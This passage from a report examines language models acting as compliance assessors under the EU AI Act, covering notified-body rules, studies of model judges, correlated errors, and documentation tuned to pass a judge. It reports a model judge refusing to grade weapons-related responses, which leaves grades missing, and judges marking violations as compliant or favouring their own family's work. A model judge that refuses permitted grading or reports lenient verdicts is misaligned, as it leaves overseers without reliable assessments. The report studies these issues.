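| A high-risk product complies | Depends on the product law | Yes, unless that law lets the manufacturer rely on harmonised standards |

For most uses listed in Annex III, no outsider examines the system before sale. The provider follows the internal control procedure in Annex VI. It checks its own quality management system, compares its technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and verifies that its development process and its plan for monitoring the system after sale match the documentation. It then signs an EU declaration of conformity. Most of this work is reading, so a company could give nearly all of it to a language model.

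Under Annex VII, a notified body examines the quality management system and the documentation. It can also get access to the training data, demand further tests, or run its own if the provider's tests do not satisfy it. As a last resort, it can inspect the trained model. A language model that only read the documentation would do just part of this work.

The exemption decision is the easiest to hand to a model and the hardest for outsiders to check. Under Article 6(4), authorities can request the provider's written reasoning, but nobody has to approve it before the system is sold. The July 2026 amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), made that reasoning less visible. The original registration form required a short summary of the grounds for exemption, as Statewatch's *Annex II* shows. The amendment deleted that entry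 and kept the one naming the condition the provider relied on, so if a model wrote a poor justification, the public could not tell from the database.

Under the amendment, a manufacturer does not need a third-party assessment merely because its product contains a high-risk AI system. If the product law lets manufacturers who follow harmonised standards assess their own products, they can still do so, but only if they have also applied standards or common specifications covering all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Notified bodies already authorised under the product laws can assess AI systems for now, if the authorities have checked their independence and competence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

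The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, is now responsible for any third-party assessment of some AI systems. These are mainly systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and systems built into very large online platforms. The Commission must assign this work to notified bodies, and can immediately withdraw it from a body that does it badly.

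According to the European Union's amendment, only designated bodies may carry out third-party conformity assessments under the Act. Anyone can commission an outside audit from another auditor, who can use whatever tools the client accepts. A report from such an auditor, or from a model, may persuade a customer, but it has no legal force as a certificate.

### Who is responsible for a wrong verdict

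Under Article 47(4), a provider that signs the declaration of conformity takes responsibility for the system's compliance, even if a model did the assessment. A contract with the model's vendor might let the provider recover some of its losses, but the authorities would still act against the provider.

Notified bodies also take full responsibility for their subcontractors' tasks and may subcontract only if the provider agrees, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 33 AI Act Subsidiaries of notified bodies and subcontracting*. Article 31(11), as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires them to have enough internal competence to evaluate work that external parties do for them. If a model's vendor counted as an external party, a notified body that could not tell a good assessment from a bad one without the model would not meet this requirement.

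Neither article has a rule for language models, so it is unclear whether using one counts as subcontracting. A notified body that runs a model on its own computers is probably using a tool. One that sends the documentation to a vendor and receives a finished assessment looks more like a body that subcontracts, and would then need the agreement of the AI system's provider. A model cannot be a notified body itself, because these bodies must be established under national law, according to the European Commission's *Article 31* page.

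Article 31 also requires notified bodies and their staff to be independent of the provider, but it does not address who made the tools they use. Suppose an AI company sells an emotion recognition system built on its own model, and the notified body uses the same model to review the documentation. The company's model would then be helping to certify its own product, even though the notified body and its staff were independent of the company.

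### Small models with legal checklists

*Who judges the judges?*, by the independent researcher Jehanne Dussert, tests model judges against legal checklists more directly than any other study. It presents GOVLLM, software that scores a chatbot's answers for compliance while people are using the chatbot. Dussert tested four small models on 49 user-chatbot exchanges to find out whether the scores can be trusted.

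Each exchange came with four yes-or-no questions about one of five subjects: transparency, human oversight, privacy, manipulation, and prompt injection (text that tries to take control of a model). For example, one question was whether the answer encouraged the user to consult a professional on a health, legal or financial matter. Dussert asked the questions in three orders. The table shows how often each judge gave the expected answers. Guessing would match them 50% of the time.

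| Judge | Original order | Reversed | Mixed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi4-mini | 71.9% | 74.5% | 60.7% | 69.1% |
| gemma3:4b | 65.8% | 64.1% | 69.1% | 66.3% |
| qwen3:1.7b | 65.3% | 58.2% | 57.1% | 60.2% |
| mistral:7b | 51.5% | 51.5% | 51.5% | 51.5% |

Changing the order of the questions changed some verdicts, even though order has no bearing on whether an answer is compliant. On privacy, phi4-mini's score fell from 77.5% to 52.5% when the questions were mixed. mistral:7b's score on each subject was the same in all three orders, but this doesn't establish that it is reliable, because a judge that gave the same answer to every question would produce the same pattern.

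In an early version of the test, the judges tended to answer "true", meaning compliant, even when there was a violation. Some models in AIReg-Bench were lenient in the same way, but to a lesser degree. Some judges described a violation in their explanation and then marked the answer compliant. Telling the judges to look for violations first reduced the problem.

Dussert also built a panel that sent each subject to the judge that had scored best on it. The panel got 72.6%, compared with 69.1% for the best single judge. This probably overstates the benefit, because Dussert used the same 49 exchanges to choose the judges and to score the panel. Averaging all four judges gave 61.8%, no better than a typical judge alone.

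These results are weak evidence about stronger models, because all four judges were small enough to run on a laptop. Each subject had at most ten exchanges, so Dussert puts the margin of error for a single subject at up to about 30 percentage points. Legal experts have not yet validated the answer key. The exchanges also test a chatbot's individual answers, while a conformity assessment covers much more of a system. But anyone who plans to rely on a larger model can easily repeat the test of question order.

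### Judges that match people

Larger models have done better at grading evidence about systemic risks, the large-scale dangers that the Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess. These duties are separate from the high-risk rules. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks, each in several rewritten forms. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.5 independently graded the responses to tasks that had no fixed answer.

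Two people graded 96 of the responses without seeing the models' grades. The table shows agreement on Cohen's kappa.

| Subject of the test | GPT and Claude | People and GPT | People and Claude | Two people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 0.86 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Cyberattacks | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Loss of control | 0.78 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
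| Manipulation | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| All | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

Overall, each model agreed with the people almost as well as the people agreed with each other. This is good evidence that the models can apply a written grading standard, as gpt-5.4 did in the regenold contest. The figures for single subjects are much less certain. For example, the kappa of 1.00 for loss of control is based on only five responses.

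Claude Sonnet 4.5 also refused to grade 12 of the sampled responses. The sample sizes show that ten of these were among the 15 about weapons, so its perfect kappa on that subject is based on only five responses. When a judge declines to grade the most dangerous material, grades are missing where a second opinion would be most valuable. An average over the remaining grades will not reveal this, so someone has to notice the missing grades and fill them in.

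Emmerson and colleagues write that their dashboard is not meant to certify models as safe or compliant, but readers may still use it that way. In a survey of 21 users, 20 said they understood what the score represented, but only 10 said they understood what it did not represent.

In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) used a model judge to identify which of the model capabilities and behavioural tendencies in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models each benchmark question tests. Researchers with expertise in AI safety, ethics and regulation first labelled 597 questions. Of three models, Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed most closely with their labels, with a kappa of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies. It then labelled all 194,955 questions in six benchmarks.

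The judge labelled no questions as being about evading human oversight, self-replication or automated AI research. A provider that submitted its results on these six benchmarks would therefore have no evidence on some of the main ways people could lose control of a model. This finding is plausible because the benchmarks mostly test general knowledge, reasoning and social bias. But the judge's average recall for capabilities was 0.76, and its recall for these three is unknown. The labelled sample probably contained few or no examples of them.

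The full run also shows that a well-validated judge can still be wrong thousands of times. The model labelled 9,502 questions as tests of whether a system can process several media, such as text and images. These made up 81% of its capability labels. Prandi and colleagues call the number highly misleading, because most of these questions are pure text and only mention something visual, such as a diagram.

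In the validation, the judge's precision for capabilities was 0.78, which would normally mean that about 22% of its capability labels were wrong. If most of the 9,502 labels are wrong, the true error rate is far higher. Either the experts had also counted such questions, or the precision figure is an average across categories that hides very low precision in one of them. In both cases, agreement with experts on a sample did not reveal the problem. People found it only when they looked at what the largest category contained.

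### When two checkers make the same mistake

An obvious safeguard is to have a second model check the first. Suppose each misses 10% of the faults in a set of systems. If they miss faults independently, both miss the same fault only 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1). If they always miss the same faults, the second model adds nothing and 10% still get through. Between these extremes, the share that both miss is:

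m² + ρm(1 − m)

Here m is the share each one misses, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if they are identical.

| Correlation between misses | Missed by both, of 1,000 faults |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 28 |
| 0.5 | 55 |
| 0.8 | 82 |
| 1 | 100 |

Even a correlation of 0.2 between the models' errors nearly triples the number of faults that go undetected. Adding more models may not help either. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 faults are of a kind that no language model notices, perhaps because the documentation leaves them out, and each model independently misses about 50 of the other 950. One model then misses 100 faults, two miss about 53, and three miss about 50. Adding more models would not find the remaining 50, but someone who tested the systems might.

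The systemic-risk pipeline gives some evidence that models share errors. On manipulation, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with each other (0.84) more than either agreed with people (0.66 and 0.71). If their errors were independent, their agreement should be roughly the product of each model's agreement with the correct grades.

The comparison needs a correction because the human grades are imperfect. Two people's grades correlated at 0.79, which suggests that one person's grades correlate at about 0.89 (the square root of 0.79) with the view they share. Dividing the two models' correlations with the human grades, 0.66 and 0.71, by 0.89 gives 0.74 and 0.80. If the models had only the human view in common, their grades would correlate at about 0.59, the product of those two figures. They actually correlate at 0.84, so the models seem to depart from the human view in the same direction.

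This estimate is rough because kappa only approximates a correlation and the human comparisons use about 50 responses, so each could easily be off by 0.2. The models' agreement with each other comes from 6,605 responses. The models might also share a sensible reading of the grading standard that the two people did not share. But AIReg-Bench shows the same pattern on legal documents, where GPT-4o and Grok 3 mini agreed with each other far more than with the experts. Two models from different companies may therefore not be independent checks.

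A model may also judge work by its own model family too favourably. *Who judges the judges?* reports that Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this on job applications, using 2,245 profiles from 24 occupations. They measured a bias of between 67% and 82% towards applications written by the judge's own family, with GPT-4o the highest. If the effect carries over to compliance, a provider could gain an advantage by using a model the certifier favours to write its documentation.

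Self-preference may not carry over to this setting. None of Dussert's four judge models favoured its own answers over other models' answers. phi4-mini scored its own answers 0.045 points lower on a scale from 0 to 1, and the other three were nearly neutral. Dussert suggests that a checklist leaves less room for a judge to reward a familiar style. In AIReg-Bench, OpenAI's models also did not consistently favour text by another OpenAI model.

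Comparisons between a model's scores for its own answers and other judges' scores for them must separate self-preference from general strictness. gemma3:4b was a strict judge overall, giving its own answers 0.849 and other models' answers about 0.860. Dussert suggests it is the most self-critical because the other judges gave its answers 0.955 on average, but that comparison doesn't account for its strictness toward other models.

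Anthropic and OpenAI have the highest overall scores on the systemic-risk dashboard, and their models did the grading. Their models may well be safer, and many of the tasks had fixed answers that needed no judge. But the published figures for agreement between human and model grades combine all 18 tested models, so they cannot show whether the judges graded models from their own company more leniently. Comparing the human and model grades separately for each company would help to answer this.

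A model may also be overconfident in its own work within a single session. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite a finding that models are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's. If a provider asks a model to draft its documentation and then assess it in the same conversation, the assessment will probably be too generous.

The best remedy for these problems is to measure how often checkers miss the same faults. A certifier can plant known faults in sample documentation, run each candidate checker on it, and count the faults that each pair misses together. A weaker checker that makes different mistakes may be more useful than a second strong one. For instance, if one model misses 10% of faults, adding a second that independently misses 20% leaves 2% undetected. Adding one that also misses 10%, but whose misses have a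 correlation of 0.5 with the first model's, leaves 5.5%. Combining a model with a rule-based program or a test of the system itself will often reduce shared misses more than adding another model.

### Documentation written for the checker

Providers already have reasons to change their documents instead of their systems, as one participant in the PASTA study admitted. A model judge makes this easier if the provider can use the same model, because the provider can rewrite a deficient document until a private copy of the judge accepts it. If each version has a 10% chance of passing and the attempts are independent, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one pass (1 − 0.9¹⁰). A team that keeps editing until the warnings disappear will get the same result, even if it doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

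Human assessors also respond to polished writing, and a provider can hire a consultant who knows what they like. But a provider can test hundreds of drafts on a language model for a few dollars, which it can't do with a human assessor. A certifier can limit this testing by keeping its model and instructions private and changing them from time to time. This helps only partly, because a document that gets a favorable result from one model will often get one from another.

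Checking claims against other evidence is a stronger defence. If the documentation describes a stop button, someone can test it. Providers also risk fines for giving authorities misleading information, which gives them a reason to be honest. The amendment lets the AI Office seal premises, question staff and order companies to give it access to their systems. These powers matter most after something has gone wrong, so they deter false statements more than they detect them.

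### Reviewers who defer to the machine

A company might respond to all these objections by having a person approve each of the model's verdicts. This works only if the reviewer would sometimes reach a different verdict from the model. According to research cited by Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, people tend to act on wrong answers that sound confident and double-check right answers that sound hesitant. A busy reviewer who has seen the model be right 50 times in a row also has little reason to read the next file closely.

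Asking a model to explain its verdicts may make unreliable ones harder to catch. In Dussert's tests, 93% of mistral:7b's explanations clearly supported the scores it gave, one of the highest rates among the four judges, but its answers on the legal checklists were barely better than guesses. A reviewer who checked only whether the reasoning fitted the verdict would have approved nearly all of them.

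Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people who oversee them can stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. But the high-risk uses listed in Annex III do not include checking compliance, so this requirement will usually not apply to a certifier's own model.

Certifiers can reduce deference to the model by having reviewers record a verdict before seeing the model's. The model then can't influence the reviewer's verdict, and every disagreement is visible. The experts in the ExploreGen study saw the model's verdict first. Recording a verdict first takes as long as reviewing without a model, so a certifier that adopts the model to save time may prefer to do it only for a random sample of files.

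### Paperwork taken for a test of the system

Like the checklist tools, a language model reading a test report cannot verify that the test took place or that the version on sale is the one that passed. Human readers have the same limitation, so the remedy is to test the system itself. Language models can help with this too, as in the systemic-risk pipeline, which questions the models it evaluates and grades their behavior.

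Actual tests can also mislead. Emmerson and colleagues tested each model on rewritten versions of each item, then calculated its average score and a worst-case score that counted only its worst response to each item. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 31B had almost the same average, about 72 out of 100, but their worst-case scores were 36 and 50. Across all 18 models, the worst-case score was between 14 and 37 points below the average, so a pass mark of 70 would be much harder to reach if a certifier used the worst-case score.

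A human reviewer also checked whether a sample of the pipeline's rewritten questions still tested the same harm as the originals. The reviewer judged that 83% did, but only 67% of those about manipulation. For the rest, even a correct grade from the judge would provide no evidence about the risk the question was meant to measure.

### The case for using models anyway

Notified bodies will never assess most of the high-risk systems on the Annex III list. For these systems, the realistic alternative to a model's assessment is often the provider's own, made under a deadline and with a commercial interest in the answer. In the Delft experiment, people who worked with AI and had no stake in the outcome classified only about two thirds of the easy systems correctly. A model that finds some of the faults a provider misses improves the assessment, provided that the provider does not relax its own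 checks as a result.

Models can also review far more material than people can. At one minute per question, a person would need about 3,250 hours to label the 194,955 benchmark questions in *Bench-2-CoP*, or almost two years of full-time work. Few certifiers could spend that long, so they would take a sample. A model can read every log entry, complaint and version of the documentation, and a person can then examine whatever stands out.

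The same advantage applies over time. Under Article 44, a notified body's certificate can last up to five years for products and four for Annex III systems, although the software may be updated every month. *Who judges the judges?* uses the term "compliance fiction" for the idea that a system stays compliant because it once passed an assessment. It proposes scoring every answer as the system gives it and suspending a model whose scores fall too low. Dussert built this mechanism but has not yet tested it in real use. Even an imperfect judge might detect a sudden change, because a constant error in its scores would not hide it.

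Consistency is a weaker argument for using AI systems as certifiers than it first appears. A company can fix the model version, the instructions and the order of the questions, keep a record of everything, and apply the same standard to every provider, which no group of human assessors can match. But Dussert's results show that an arbitrary choice, such as the order of the questions, can change the verdict. Fixing the order makes the result repeatable, but if the chosen order is a bad one, every provider gets the same error.

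If most certifiers used the same model, a fault that the model tends to miss could pass in thousands of products, whereas a single inspector's mistake affects only the systems that inspector reviews. Certifiers therefore have a reason to use different methods, even if one model is slightly better than the rest.

### Advising a certifier and replacing one

Regulators have started to use language models as assistants. The US Food and Drug Administration introduced a tool called Elsa in June 2025 to help its staff read, write and summarise, including summarising reported side effects. The European Union's amendment gives automation a more limited role, asking the AI Office to develop a questionnaire, including through an automated tool, to help deployers assess a system's impact on fundamental rights. In both cases, people remain responsible for the decision.

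The law is clear enough, but in practice the difference between a model advising a certifier and replacing one depends on what the certifier still reads. Suppose a certifier who reads everything finds 80% of faults, a model finds 90%, and they miss faults independently.

| Arrangement | Faults found, of 100 |
|---|---|
| Certifier reads everything without a model | 80 |
| Model alone | 90 |
| Both read everything, and a fault counts if either finds it | 98 |
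| Certifier accepts every flag and reads half of what the model passed | 94 |
| Certifier reads only what the model flagged and can dismiss a flag | 72 |

The last arrangement is the worst of the five, because the certifier never sees the faults that the model misses and then dismisses some of the faults that it finds. It is also the most tempting, because it saves the most time and keeps a person in charge of every reported fault. It reduces false alarms, which the table leaves out, so it suits tasks where those are the main problem. In certification, missed faults usually matter more.

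These figures assume that the certifier and the model miss faults independently. If the certifier could find only faults that the model also finds, the two reading everything together would catch 90 faults rather than 98. A human certifier therefore adds more by doing what the model cannot, such as visiting the provider, asking for a missing record or trying the system on an unusual case, than by rereading the same documents.

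A sensible rule for a certifier is to let the model add checks but never remove them. The model can then flag passages that deserve attention or claims that need proof, and its mistakes will mostly waste reviewers' time. Before letting the model clear anything without review, the certifier should measure how many faults remain in a random sample of files the model has cleared, as with the thresholds for referring doubtful classifications. It should also include a few files with known faults in the reviewers' ordinary work without telling them. If the reviewers pass the same faulty files as the model, the model is in effect making the decision, even though a reviewer signs the certificate.
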